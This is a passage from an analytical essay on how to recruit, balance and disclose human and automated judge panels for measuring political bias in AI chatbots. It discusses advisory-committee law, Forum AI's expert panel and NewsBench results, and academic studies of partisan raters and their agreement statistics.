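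The government has also looked beyond the AI it buys. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deception, proposed that a company may be deceiving consumers if it steers its AI towards ideological aims it does not disclose. A notice in the terms of service would not be enough, according to National Law Review's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Output Steering*. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, urged the commission to withdraw the proposal. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government is not permitted to make itself the arbiter of truth.

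A vendor facing these rules can't know which official will judge its model, but it knows who is president, so it will be tempted to pick judges whose approval that president's officials are likely to respect. The panel may be competent, but the vendor would have chosen its members by guessing what the customer wants, and would have a reason to replace them when the administration changed.

### "Fairly balanced" committees

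An older standard for balance comes from the US Federal Advisory Committee Act, which Congress passed in 1972 to control the many outside groups that advise the government. The Act requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions the committee performs. It also calls for provisions to stop the appointing authority or any special interest from inappropriately influencing the advice. The Act covers groups that federal agencies set up or use for advice, so it would not normally bind a company choosing its own panel. Evaluators can still learn from it because people who felt left out have sued, and courts have had to consider what balance means.

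In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods* (1989), consumer groups complained that a food safety committee had members from the food industry but no consumer advocate. They lost by two votes to one in an appeals court in Washington, and each judge took a different view. Judge Friedman found the membership balanced enough for a technical task. Judge Silberman thought the question unsuitable for a court, since the possible points of view are practically endless and choosing among them is a political decision. Judge Edwards would have ruled for the consumer groups.

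The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the west coast, took Silberman's view in *Center for Policy Analysis on Trade and Health v. Office of the United States Trade Representative* (2008). A public-health group wanted its perspective represented on industry-dominated trade committees. The court refused to review their membership because the law gave it no meaningful standard for deciding which viewpoints they needed.

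A court did enforce the requirement in *NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund v. Barr* (2020). Attorney General William Barr had appointed a commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement. Judge John Bates, of the federal trial court in Washington, ruled that the commission was not fairly balanced because policing also affects the people whom the police stop, arrest and are supposed to protect. He later allowed the commission's report to be published, but with a notice that the commission had not complied with the Act.

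Whether a court will enforce balance therefore depends on where the case arises and how obvious the imbalance is. Imbalance is easy to establish when every member of a committee comes from the same profession. It is harder to establish for a panel of two free-market conservatives and one nationalist, where Silberman's objection fully applies because no neutral formula sets the right proportions.

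The Act's reference to a committee's functions is more useful to an evaluator than the word "balanced". A panel that scores fidelity to conservatism needs several kinds of conservative and doesn't need a liberal, while one that scores neutrality between the parties needs people from both sides. Critics who object that the first panel has no liberals have misunderstood its task, which the recruiter can prevent by stating the task when it announces the names.

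Federal practice also separates members who speak for a group from members who give their own expert judgement. Experts normally have to disclose financial interests and follow ethics rules, while representatives largely do not, because they are expected to have an interest. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found agencies appointing experts as "representatives" and so skipping the checks for conflicts of interest. An evaluator could make the same mistake by calling a think-tank analyst a representative of conservatism and not asking who funds the think tank, so it is safer to ask every judge about funding.

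Agencies setting up a committee at their own discretion must also prepare a plan for balance, in which they consider a cross-section of people who are affected, interested and qualified. Evaluators should do the same by having the recruiter write down, before collecting any names, what the panel is for, which viewpoints that purpose requires and where to look for them. Anyone can then check whether the recruiter followed the plan, even though there is no way to prove that the panel is balanced in general.

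### Publishing how the panel was chosen

A recruiter that kept records at each stage can publish a short account of the selection. For six judges of answers about conservatism and immigration, it might read like this:

The laboratory collected 48 names: 18 from its staff, 24 from a nomination search that began in three conservative circles, and 6 from an open call. It approached 30 people, of whom 18 favour free markets and fairly open borders and 12 want much lower immigration. Three of the 18 declined, as did eight of the 12, most of whom did not want to help an AI company. The other 19 took a trial task. Nine failed it, three had financial interests in the laboratory or its competitors, and the legal department vetoed one because of a pending lawsuit. The remaining six earn $150 an hour regardless of the scores they give, the same rate as the judges of liberalism. The laboratory sells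 the model under test and paid for the whole evaluation.

The selection may have been biased, though nothing in this account proves it. Two-thirds of the restrictionists refused, compared with one in six of the free-marketeers, so the four restrictionists who accepted may be unusually friendly to AI companies. It also matters who marked the trial and how many of the nine people who failed came from each group. If the marker favoured open borders and most of the people who failed did not, the laboratory should have someone else mark the trials again.

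Experts who declined to join can distort a panel as much as those the recruiter rejected, and recruiters rarely mention them. The laboratory should ask for their reasons and publish the totals. If several object to having their verdicts used to build an automated judge, the laboratory might change the terms and approach them again.

The organisation usually needs to publish only how many candidates it rejected and why. Naming them would embarrass people who had only agreed to be considered, and could damage the careers of those rejected for their opinions. The organisation should tell each rejected candidate the reason privately and give them a chance to correct a mistake. Someone outside the organisation, preferably from another political tradition, can read the full file and report whether the published totals match it.

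The account should list each judge's employers over the past few years, political offices, advocacy work and financial interests in AI companies. It should also name the main funders of each judge's employer and note any funders that own shares in the company under test. Pay matters too, because a very low rate leaves the work to people whose institutions already support them, and a generous one can make a judge anxious to be invited back. Meta refused to say whether it paid Starbuck, so readers could not consider either possibility.

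General principles, such as those Forum AI has stated for its expert panel, cannot replace this account, because a recruiter can sincerely follow good principles and still start from a list of friends.

The hardest decision is whether to name the judges. A description such as "six conservative experts" could mean almost anyone. Adherents who know the names can say whether they accept these people, find conflicts of interest that a form missed, and compare the verdicts with what the judges have written elsewhere. Naming the judges also discourages careless work.

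But named judges may score to please an audience, especially if an employer will read their verdicts, and other people will refuse to serve. James had spent decades in public life and could answer her critics in a national newspaper. A junior academic facing a similar petition would have a much harder time, and the conservative professors who hide their politics until tenure would presumably never volunteer. Complete openness would therefore introduce its own bias, towards senior people who have secure jobs and can tolerate public criticism.

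Most panels should publish the judges' names and backgrounds but identify each judge's verdicts only by a code. Adherents can then object to a judge, while an employer can't easily find out how that judge marked a particular answer. Judges with a good reason can stay anonymous if the outside reader confirms who they are and the recruiter reports how many there are. If more than half the panel is anonymous, its verdicts shouldn't carry a tradition's name, because adherents can't say whether they accept most of the people speaking for them.

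Codes protect judges less on a small panel. If only one of the six judges wants much lower immigration, publishing that strand's scores separately reveals how that person voted. Before reporting a strand's results, the recruiter needs either at least three judges in that strand or the consent of the one or two it has.

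## A published example: Forum AI's expert panel

Forum AI, a company that sells evaluations of AI models, has published enough about its experts for an outsider to follow the process from recruitment to scoring. Campbell Brown, a former CNN anchor who later ran news partnerships at Meta, founded it in 2025 with Robbie Goldfarb, who had worked on AI trust and safety at Meta. Its panel judges whether answers about the news are neutral. It doesn't test whether an answer is faithful to conservatism, liberalism or socialism, but anyone testing that would face most of the same choices.

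### The roster and the money

The company launched with a network of more than 500 experts. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) names the Democratic former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, the Republican former House Speaker Kevin McCarthy, the historian Niall Ferguson, the CNN anchor Fareed Zakaria and the journalist Salena Zito. TheWrap's *Ex-Meta Executive, CNN Anchor Campbell Brown Launches Forum AI With $3 Million* adds the conservative commentator Scott Jennings and the former Colombian president Iván Duque. HumanX's *Campbell Brown*, a 2026 conference profile, also names Antony Blinken, Joe Biden's secretary of state. Partner institutions include two conservative think tanks, the Hudson Institute and the Manhattan Institute, and two foreign policy think tanks, the Atlantic Council and the Carnegie Endowment.

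Forum AI pays some of its experts and gives others shares. Still others, according to Axios, joined because they want chatbots to cite them. Its customers, which HumanX describes as AI laboratories, other businesses and government contractors, pay a monthly fee. The company also sells data for training models on delicate questions. It therefore has reasons to be too harsh and reasons to be too lenient, since a harsh report could attract laboratories that want help but also annoy one that already pays.

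Two other connections are worth disclosing. Perplexity, whose AI search service competes with the big chatbots, invested in Forum AI through its venture fund. Summers was on OpenAI's board when Forum AI announced him as an expert, though he left a month later. Forum AI is still more independent than a laboratory that grades its own model, but its reports would be easier to trust if each one named the customers whose models it covered.

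### Four principles for choosing experts

Forum AI's *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* sets out four principles:

1. Experts can reason dispassionately about contested issues.
2. They have public reputations that they want to protect.
3. Together they can reason better than current AI systems about the hardest political questions.
4. They differ in profession as well as in viewpoint.

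The first principle allows partisans but requires them to understand the main schools of thought on a subject and to state each one fairly, as a federal judge or a seasoned foreign correspondent should. The company wants both parties on its panel but warns that pursuing a "perfectly balanced nose count" can make it harder to find independent thinkers.

This has some merit, because three Republicans and three Democrats who each repeat their party's line would split three to three on every hard answer, which the evaluator could have predicted without hiring them. But the recruiter has to decide who counts as fair-minded, and one who misjudges where the political centre lies could fill a panel with calm, thoughtful people who all lean left. The evaluator can avoid this by looking for fair-minded people in each party and also counting how many come from each.

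The company illustrates the fourth principle with a hypothetical example of a disputed military strike. A former policymaker can interpret what officials are signalling, a reporter can separate first-hand accounts from recycled claims, and an academic can supply the history. The company admits that the third principle is the most ambitious. It is also the hardest to check, because if experts and a model disagree about whether an answer is fair, a referee who is neither would have to decide which reasoned better.

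### From an interview to a gold label

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experts' opinions become a score. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, also worked on the study that used ordinary Americans as judges.

The company starts by interviewing senior people, such as former intelligence directors, and has spent several hundred hours on these interviews across all its subjects. Interviewers show the experts real answers from AI models and ask what they noticed, what they compared it with and what would have changed their minds. This works better than asking for general principles, because almost everyone favours balance in principle, and their differences appear only when they judge a particular paragraph.

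A small group of the company's own experts then turns the transcripts into written standards, with examples of answers that pass and fail, and revises the standards until outside experts can apply them consistently. For neutrality, the senior experts settled on a flowchart in which the judge first decides what kind of prompt the user wrote and then applies the rule for that kind. The table shows four of the rules, with made-up prompts about the steel tariff.

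| Kind of prompt | Example | What a neutral answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | "Make the case for a 25% tariff on steel." | Makes the case. Refusing to do so is a failure. |
| Loaded | "Why do greedy steel bosses get to rob us with tariffs?" | Corrects the premise without swinging to the other side. |
| Normative | "Should the US tax imported steel?" | Presents the arguments without steering the user. |
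| Open-ended | "How should I think about steel tariffs?" | Calls the issue complex only if it explains the complexity. |

The rule for directed prompts sensibly avoids penalising a model for doing what the user asked. But the slogan-filled reply about the child payment could pass, since that reply argues one side as requested.

Another pool of people, largely separate from the senior experts, applies the standards to a sample of answers. It includes tenured scholars of the subject and journalists who have covered it for decades. Two people from this pool labelled each set of answers for neutrality without seeing each other's verdicts, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. Sometimes experts disagree about something deeper than the wording of a rule, which Goldfarb and colleagues call "reasonable pluralism". A larger group then considers the answer and, if it can't agree, decides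 by majority vote.

The results are the gold labels. Engineers then adjust an automated judge to match these labels as closely as possible, but they are not allowed to change the standards at this stage to make the match look better.

A majority vote gives the company a definite label for every answer, but a three-to-two decision produces the same label as a unanimous one. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that this loses information and plan to label ambiguous answers as ambiguous. A panel that judges fidelity would need such a label from the start, like the "disputed" mark in the housing specification.

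### How closely the judges agreed

The company aimed for an alpha of 0.67 for agreement between experts. The figures below come from answers it set aside while building the automated judge, about 160 for neutrality and about 100 for direction of lean. Only answers that had failed on neutrality were assessed for lean.

| Verdict | Alpha between two experts | 95% confidence interval | Automated judge's F1 |
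|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 0.60 to 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Left, right or other | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.78 | 0.79 |

The experts met the target for neutrality and just missed it for lean. Both confidence intervals include the 0.67 target, so neither result is conclusive. The target is also modest, since Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, recommended drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.80.

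F1 measures how well the automated judge finds what the experts found. Suppose experts fail 40 of 160 answers, and the automated judge fails 44, including 34 of those 40. Its precision, the share of its own failures that the experts agree with, is 34 ÷ 44, or 0.77. Its recall, the share of the experts' failures that it caught, is 34 ÷ 40, or 0.85. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

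In this example, F1 is 0.81. A judge that failed all 160 answers would have perfect recall, but its precision would be only 0.25 and its F1 0.40.

The company's F1 scores of 0.86 for neutrality and 0.79 for lean are averages across labels, with more weight given to common labels. If every label counts equally, the neutrality score hardly changes, at 0.85, but the lean score drops to 0.73 because the automated judge did worse on the less common labels. Both still exceed the company's target of 0.70.

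The F1 of 0.86 and the alpha of 0.72 can't be compared directly, because alpha corrects for chance agreement and F1 doesn't. Roughly 100 of the 160 answers failed on neutrality, and with that split, an alpha of 0.72 means that the two experts gave the same verdict on about 87% of answers. The automated judge matched the final labels on 86%, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. This is a good result, and about as much as anyone could ask of it. The two experts disagreed on about 20 answers, and the labels for those depended on one senior expert.

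### NewsBench

In May 2026 the company published its first large set of results, Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*. It put 3,136 prompts to four chatbots and scored 12,542 responses for accuracy, neutrality and the quality of their sources. Almost a quarter of the responses failed on neutrality. Most of the failures with a direction leaned the same way for each chatbot:

| Chatbot | Usual direction | Ratio to the other direction | Share in that direction on election prompts |
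|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Left | 16 to 1 | 92% |
| Claude | Left | 13 to 1 | 100% |
| Gemini | Left | 5 to 1 | 90% |
| Grok | Right | 4 to 1 | 76% |

The ratios don't show how often each chatbot failed. A chatbot with 17 slanted answers and one with 1,700 could both have a ratio of 16 to 1, and the company's post doesn't give separate failure rates for neutrality. The post also says 90% of answers about the midterm elections were flawed, but that figure includes factual errors and citations of outlets controlled by foreign states, so it isn't a measure of political bias.

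The company gave each chatbot the statements "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". ChatGPT agreed with both. Grok took the conservative position both times, while Claude and Gemini discussed each statement without endorsing it. This pair shows the method at its best because anyone can check the verdict by comparing a chatbot's two answers, whatever they think of voter ID.

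The failure rate of almost a quarter is uncertain. The company calls the responses "expert-judged", but its automated judge scored them, and this judge agreed with the experts 86% of the time. In the paper's test, it wrongly failed roughly 15% of the answers that experts passed, and missed roughly 15% of those they failed. If it makes mistakes at the same rates on the chatbots' answers, and experts would fail 13% of them, the automated judge would catch 11% and wrongly fail another 13%, for a total of 24%. The true rate could then be about half the published one. However, the test included extra examples of rare kinds of answer, and the automated judge may make fewer mistakes on ordinary ones. Having experts read a random sample of a few hundred NewsBench responses would show whether the published rate is too high.

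The same errors are a weaker objection to the results on the direction of bias. If the automated judge sometimes confused left with right at random, its mistakes would pull a ratio of 16 to 1 closer to even, so random error can't explain why ChatGPT's failures leaned so heavily to the left. The lean could still come from the raters, if they shared a tendency to notice left-wing framings more readily than right-wing ones or to judge them more strictly.

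Anthropic asked to review the data behind the results, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI does not publish its test prompts, because companies could then train their models to do well on those prompts alone. This precaution is reasonable, but it prevents outsiders from scoring the same answers themselves. Forum AI could let a few reviewers from different political traditions read a sample in confidence.

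### Who set the labels

Forum AI has not named the two experts who labelled the neutrality answers or the senior expert who settled their disagreements, and it has not disclosed their politics, so nobody outside the company can interpret the alpha of 0.72. That figure would be impressive for a Trump supporter and a progressive, but roughly what one would expect for two moderate journalists from the same newsroom.

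The omission is odd because Forum AI argues so strongly for openness. Brown told Axios that people don't know who trains AI models or what credentials those trainers have. Forum AI's *The Disappearing Expert* argues that people can trust expertise again only if they can see the experts behind it, including "their perspective". The company also seems to have this information, since its *Expert-in-the-Loop* describes detailed internal profiles of experts' work history, publications and affiliations.

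One answer that failed in NewsBench shows why the raters' politics matter. When asked why fewer women than men enter technology jobs, Grok speculated that differences in interests and "cognitive profiles" explain most of the gap. Some people would call this a right-wing talking point, while others would call it a disputed reading of real research, stated too confidently, and so a problem with accuracy more than neutrality. Two raters who share an opinion about the research will probably agree about the answer, and their agreement will raise alpha.

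The company's staff also have more influence than the roster suggests. They choose whom to interview and turn the interviews into standards. Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* says the company refers the hardest decisions to its bipartisan panel and its own leadership team. The published accounts don't specify what, if anything, Ferguson, Zakaria, Blinken or McCarthy contributed to the neutrality standards, so a reader who trusts NewsBench because of those names may be trusting people who never saw the rules.

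### Reputation as a safeguard

Forum AI chooses famous experts mainly because they have reputations to protect. It argues that someone who has spent decades becoming known for sound judgement will not risk that to please a client, and that other people would notice if they did. It contrasts these experts with anonymous raters, who could give in to pressure without anyone finding out.

This is a good argument for publishing names, but a published name protects a verdict only if the public can connect the two. McCarthy would not be embarrassed by a bad label that an unnamed scholar produced using the staff's standard. The company doesn't want its most eminent experts to do this work. One of its founders argues in *When AI Needs Judgment, Not Just Data* that experts shouldn't spend their time labelling thousands of responses. Publishing names therefore protects the gold labels less than the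 interviews. The company could strengthen that protection by asking several people on its public roster to read a sample of the labels and sign a statement of how many they would have changed.

Reputation can also tempt named judges to please an audience, and a television host has viewers to keep.

The second argument against anonymous crowds is that most people don't know enough. The company's example is an answer about nuclear negotiations with Iran. An ordinary reader can tell whether it is clear and polite, but may not know whether it gives each side's strongest argument or a weak version. This is convincing for foreign policy, where a rater can't notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it. It is much less convincing for the voter ID prompts, because it doesn't take decades of experience to notice that a chatbot has agreed with two opposite statements.

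To show that expertise matters, Goldfarb and colleagues tested how well their automated judge identified bad sources in chatbots' answers, compared with two judges that AI coding agents had built without expert guidance. On Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, the expert-guided judge scored 0.79 against the experts' labels, and the other two scored 0.30 and 0.03. But the experts' definition of a bad source included all commercial content, and nobody had told the coding agents this. The comparison therefore mostly shows that an automated judge can't apply a definition it hasn't been given. It also tested only judgments about sources, so it provides no evidence that experts judge neutrality better than other people do.

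Research on expertise only partly supports the company's approach. The paper relies on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that experts develop reliable intuitions when their field has regular patterns and they get enough feedback to learn them. A doctor finds out whether the patient recovered, but someone who judges an article neutral rarely finds out that they were wrong, because no later event proves it. Goldfarb and colleagues reply that written procedures make expert judgement more dependable. The alphas partly support this, but experts who follow the procedures and agree with one another can still all be wrong.

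### Whether dispassion removes committed adherents

It is right to choose people who can see both sides for a panel that judges neutrality. A campaigner who marks down every answer that mentions the opposing case couldn't do the job. But the company doesn't insist on moderates. Jennings, for example, defends Trump on television.

But some beliefs make it hard to sound dispassionate. A conservative who thinks abortion kills a child may regard a calm survey of both positions as a moral failure, as most people would regard a balanced answer about slavery. A socialist may object that a "neutral" account of rents already assumes that private landlords will exist. Both could know the opposing arguments well and still lose a place to someone who cares less about the question. Moderates have an easier time because the usual way of presenting a debate rarely offends them.

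The standards could reinforce this effect. Goldfarb and colleagues say the standards closely follow editorial norms in government agencies, political institutions and major news organisations. Those norms have the advantage of long use, and people who disagree about politics can apply many of them. But many Trump supporters and many socialists distrust these institutions and could fairly ask why such institutions should define neutrality. The company does not claim that its definition is the only one or the best.

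Selecting for dispassion would do more damage on a panel that judges fidelity. The housing panel includes representative judges because active socialists accept them, and a tenants' organiser may have earned that acceptance by being angry about rents for twenty years. Rejecting the organiser for being passionate would leave the specialists to guess what the movement thinks. It makes more sense to test whether candidates can apply the rubric to answers they dislike, for example by asking a supporter of rent caps to mark a well-argued socialist case against caps. A candidate who marks that case fairly need not be dispassionate.

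Forum AI observes that conservatives hold diverse opinions on many topics and that labelling text for these perspectives takes deep expertise. But its published verdicts are only left, right or other, so a free-trade answer and a protectionist one could both be labelled "right".

### Former officials and present-day movements

McCarthy's career shows that a person's former office may be poor evidence of what a movement thinks now. House Republicans backed him for Speaker in January 2023. Nine months later, eight of them joined the Democrats to remove him, while 210 voted to keep him. He had the confidence of most Republicans in Congress that year, and he knows how they reason. But we can't infer from his former title whether conservative voters would accept him as speaking for them after the 2026 midterms.

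A president appointed Blinken and the Senate confirmed him, so Democratic voters never chose him to speak for them. Many on the party's left strongly opposed his policy on Gaza. Zakaria and Ferguson have large audiences, but people may listen to someone for years without wanting that person to represent them. Zito, by contrast, has spent much of her career reporting from towns that support Trump, so she could be a good specialist judge of what people there believe, whatever her own politics.

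None of this disqualifies them from a neutrality panel, which doesn't need anyone to speak for a movement. It still matters because the company uses the word "bipartisan" to assure readers that both sides can trust the results. A panel can include famous people from both parties and still have no one a nationalist conservative or a democratic socialist would trust. None of the Americans named at the launch is a socialist. For a test of fidelity, the roster could only be a list of candidates for adherents to accept or reject.

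Even a better roster would not show how much the labels depend on who made them. Goldfarb and colleagues write that expert consensus is not the same as objective truth, and that they don't yet know whether a different, equally qualified panel would have produced materially different labels. They call it a priority to find out by recruiting more evaluators and comparing different combinations.

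## Testing whether a different panel would reach a different result

Goldfarb and colleagues report that Forum AI's experts reached an alpha of 0.72 on neutrality, but those experts all came from one company's pool. Whether another pool would have produced the same labels depends partly on how much judges' politics affects their verdicts. Political scientists have studied this for decades because they rely on experts to say where parties stand.

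### Experts who place parties on a scale

Since 1999, academics have placed Europe's political parties on scales such as left to right for the Chapel Hill Expert Survey. In the 2024 wave, 609 political scientists placed 279 parties in 31 countries (Rovny, Polk and colleagues, 2025, *The 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey on political party positioning in Europe*). Researchers who use language models to place parties still check the results against this survey.

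Nobody can look up a party's true position, so the organisers compare the experts with one another and with other sources. *Measuring party positions in Europe* (Bakker, de Vries and colleagues, 2012) reports these comparisons for the 2010 wave. On a left-right scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of experts' placements averaged about 0.9 for British and German parties and 1.9 for Romanian parties. The experts' average placements correlated at 0.886 with those of ordinary voters, but at only 0.575 with scores from party manifestos, some of which were years older. Although voters and academics differ in education and politics, the 0.886 correlation suggests that both would put the parties in much the same order, but not necessarily at the same points.

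Other researchers have surveyed different experts about the same parties, which is close to recruiting a second panel. Hooghe, Bakker and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of the 2002 and 2006 Chapel Hill expert surveys*, found a correlation of 0.87 between the Chapel Hill results and one such survey on whether 72 western European parties wanted a stronger European Parliament. The results for eastern Europe also closely matched those of a separate survey, although few experts were on both lists. Hooghe and colleagues accept that all the surveys could share a bias but consider this implausible. A shared bias is harder to dismiss for a panel on conservatism than for surveys of parties' views on Europe, because experts who share a profession may have missed the same strands of a movement.

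The Chapel Hill organisers also asked which European issues divided each party internally, but dropped the question because the answers were unreliable. The "disputed" mark may be unreliable too, because a judge who uses it has to know what other strands would accept. The mark is still useful, but judges from those strands should confirm it.

In *Experts' political preferences and their impact on ideological bias* (2010), the Italian political scientist Luigi Curini tested whether experts' own politics affected where they placed parties. Using a survey by Kenneth Benoit and Michael Laver, he estimated each expert's own position from the answers and found ideological bias in almost 16% of the cases he analysed, especially for right-wing parties. Benoit and Laver had found only seven parties, out of 387, that experts gave a more extreme score if they disliked them. All seven were populist right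 or conservative-nationalist. Both figures measure how often experts' politics affected the placements, not by how many points.

Curini also found that the bias was negligible when experts answered more specific policy questions. An evaluator should therefore expect less bias from asking judges whether an answer accepts a tariff on Canadian steel than from asking how conservative the answer is. Specific questions can't replace the verdict on fidelity, but the evaluator can use them to tell whether judges disagree about what an answer says or about whether that position is conservative.

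Experts may also use the same scale differently. To measure this, de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions*, analysed how 666 experts in 48 countries placed three invented parties. One party wanted heavy redistribution, another wanted small government, and the third favoured welfare policies within a market economy. American experts placed the third party noticeably further left than most other experts did. Because everyone had read the same description, the difference had to come from how they used the scale. The researchers then modelled each placement like this:

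placement = shift + stretch × true position + error

An expert with a positive shift places every party too far right, and one with a stretch above 1 exaggerates the distances between parties. Correcting for both made little difference overall. The original and corrected positions of 434 parties had a correlation of 0.992, though some parties' positions changed more.

An evaluator can use this method by giving every judge the same few invented answers to mark. A judge who gives all of them low marks may be strict, but one who gives low marks only to the answers that favour child payments may have a political reason.

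### Partisans who read the same AI answers

The largest test of this kind on AI answers is the study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. Their 10,007 American respondents made 180,126 assessments by comparing pairs of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. They saw a left slant in models from all eight companies, while Democrats saw one in models from seven.

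One answer, from an Alibaba model, argued for abolishing the death penalty because life has value and people deserve a second chance. It didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers can notice these omissions whether or not they support the death penalty, which may be why the parties agreed as much as they did.

In a later run that Hall describes in *AI's Political Architecture*, Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats, but Democrats still saw it in three of the five major models. A panel of Democrats would therefore have reported a smaller slant than a panel of Republicans, mostly in the same direction. This is good evidence that a finding of slant can hold when the judges change. It is weaker evidence that the answers were unfair, because both parties can share a mistaken idea of what is neutral. Hall also warns that a factually correct answer may not seem neutral.

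Judges may also bring expectations about a particular chatbot. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Telling participants that ChatGPT was biased against them increased that belief in both parties. An evaluator should therefore hide the models' names from judges and not tell them what earlier tests found.

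In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) did hide them. Their 7,434 participants rated answers on 20 disputed issues, such as abortion and school vouchers. The researchers grouped participants by their position on each issue and converted their ratings to a scale from 0 (strong disapproval) to 1 (strong approval). The last column below is the simple average of the two sides.

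| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Grok 4.1 without special instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 giving both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The first three rows have the same average, although two of them describe answers that please one side and annoy the other. A panel with more conservatives than liberals would have ranked the first answer well above the second, and a panel with more liberals would have done the opposite. Either panel would have given Grok nearly the same score as before.

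Participants' opinions didn't follow one left-right line. Their positions on labour unions and the death penalty, for example, had little to do with whether they were liberal or conservative overall. Factions within a tradition probably overlap in the same way. A conservative may side with the free-market faction on tariffs but with the family-focused faction on child payments, so the evaluator should record which side each judge takes on the issue in the prompt.

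Judges' politics affects some tasks more than others. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccines by who or what each comment was about, whether that person had been vaccinated, and whether the comment expressed regret. Agreement between Democrats and Republicans (kappa) was 0.51 for subject, 0.44 for vaccination and 0.42 for regret. Political affiliation made a statistically significant difference only to the first task, on which the two parties agreed most. The level of agreement between parties is therefore a poor guide to political bias.

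Politics has a clearer effect on judgements of offensiveness. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a survey of research on disagreement between labellers, cites a study in which conservatives were less likely to flag slurs against black people and more likely to label African American English as offensive. Judging fidelity to a tradition is probably more like judging offensiveness than judging vaccination status, because it requires a value judgement.

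Studies comparing experts with lay judges on fidelity are hard to find. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that crowd workers' combined ratings of the truth of political statements tended to rise with those of professional fact-checkers. A crowd might therefore replace some experts in checking an answer's factual claims, but the result doesn't show that a crowd could tell whether an answer has misused Burke.

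### Automated judges that agree with each other

Using several automated judges is a cheap way to imitate a second panel. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios on subjects such as minimum wages and surveillance cameras. They chose three automated judges that had shown different leanings in early trials: Grok 4.1 on the right, GPT-4.1 mini on the left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the middle. Despite these leanings, the judges agreed very well. Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, ranged from about 0.84 to 0.91 between pairs of judges.

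The judges rated each reply from 0 to 20 on ten traits, five liberal and five conservative, and a formula converted the ratings to a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Khetan and Khetan also had the judges score three control answers. The left-leaning answer averaged 50.1 and the right-leaning one −62.3. The balanced answer should have scored near zero but averaged 15.5, and the judges agreed on it more closely than on the other two, with a standard deviation of 1.6.

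Their formula may explain much of the error. It counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a liberal trait and "moral certainty" as a conservative one, and a balanced answer usually has a lot of nuance and little certainty. Suppose a judge gives an answer 18 for nuance, 4 for certainty and 10, the midpoint, for everything else. The formula subtracts 10 from each rating and multiplies the result by the trait's weight, which is 0.875 for nuance and −1 for certainty:

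(18 − 10) × 0.875 + (4 − 10) × (−1) = 7 + 6 = 13

The answer scores 13 points to the left even though it contains no liberal opinion. Replacing one of the judges wouldn't help, because the new judge would use the same formula. Human judges who share a rubric can also agree on an error. If the rubric treated opposition to all new spending as a sign of conservatism, three careful conservatives who followed it might all give a failing mark to a sound argument for child payments. The evaluator should therefore have a few judges mark some answers without the rubric and see whether the verdicts change.

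Models can also share errors that don't come from a rubric. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content and 2.0% of far-right content. Two automated judges that make these errors could agree on many articles and be wrong about most of them.

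*Ideology as a Problem* (Xia, Tang and Li, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a small Alibaba model labelled nearly every post "left", regardless of how people had labelled it. Adjusting the model's output using a fifth of the human labels raised its accuracy from 45% to 66%. As with gold labels, the adjustment only brings the model's labels closer to those of the people who labelled the posts.

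High overall agreement can also hide disagreement on a particular topic. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), two automated judges gave the same label to 93.9% of 27,828 answers. Their political stance scores correlated at 0.923 overall but only 0.400 on gun control. One comparison, involving Grok's answers about Nazism, changed direction depending on the judge because the judges had scored one-word answers differently. Reporting agreement by topic and repeating the analysis with each judge alone revealed both problems.

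An evaluator could also train a separate automated judge on each group's verdicts. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) did this with comments on news about LGBTQ+ people, training one model on Republicans' labels, one on Democrats' and one on independents'. The models' labels differed less than the human groups' labels did, although some partisan difference remained. Such judges are useful for scoring thousands of answers, but they may understate how divided the humans were, so the evaluator should measure the division from the human verdicts.

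### How the voting rule changes the score

Even with the same verdicts from the same judges, the result can depend on how the evaluator combines them. *When Experts Disagree* (Lindstädt, Proksch and Slapin, 2018) gives an example from the Chapel Hill survey. On economic policy, some experts placed France's Front National on the left and others placed it on the right. Its average position was centre-right, where the fewest experts had put it. Poland's Civic Platform had a similar average, but the experts who placed it agreed that it was centre-right.

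Lindstädt and colleagues suggest how experts could split over a populist party's economic programme. Most would see it as right-wing, while a minority would notice the subsidies and state intervention and see it as left-wing. The researchers say neither view is wrong. Conservatives could divide over a child payment in the same way.

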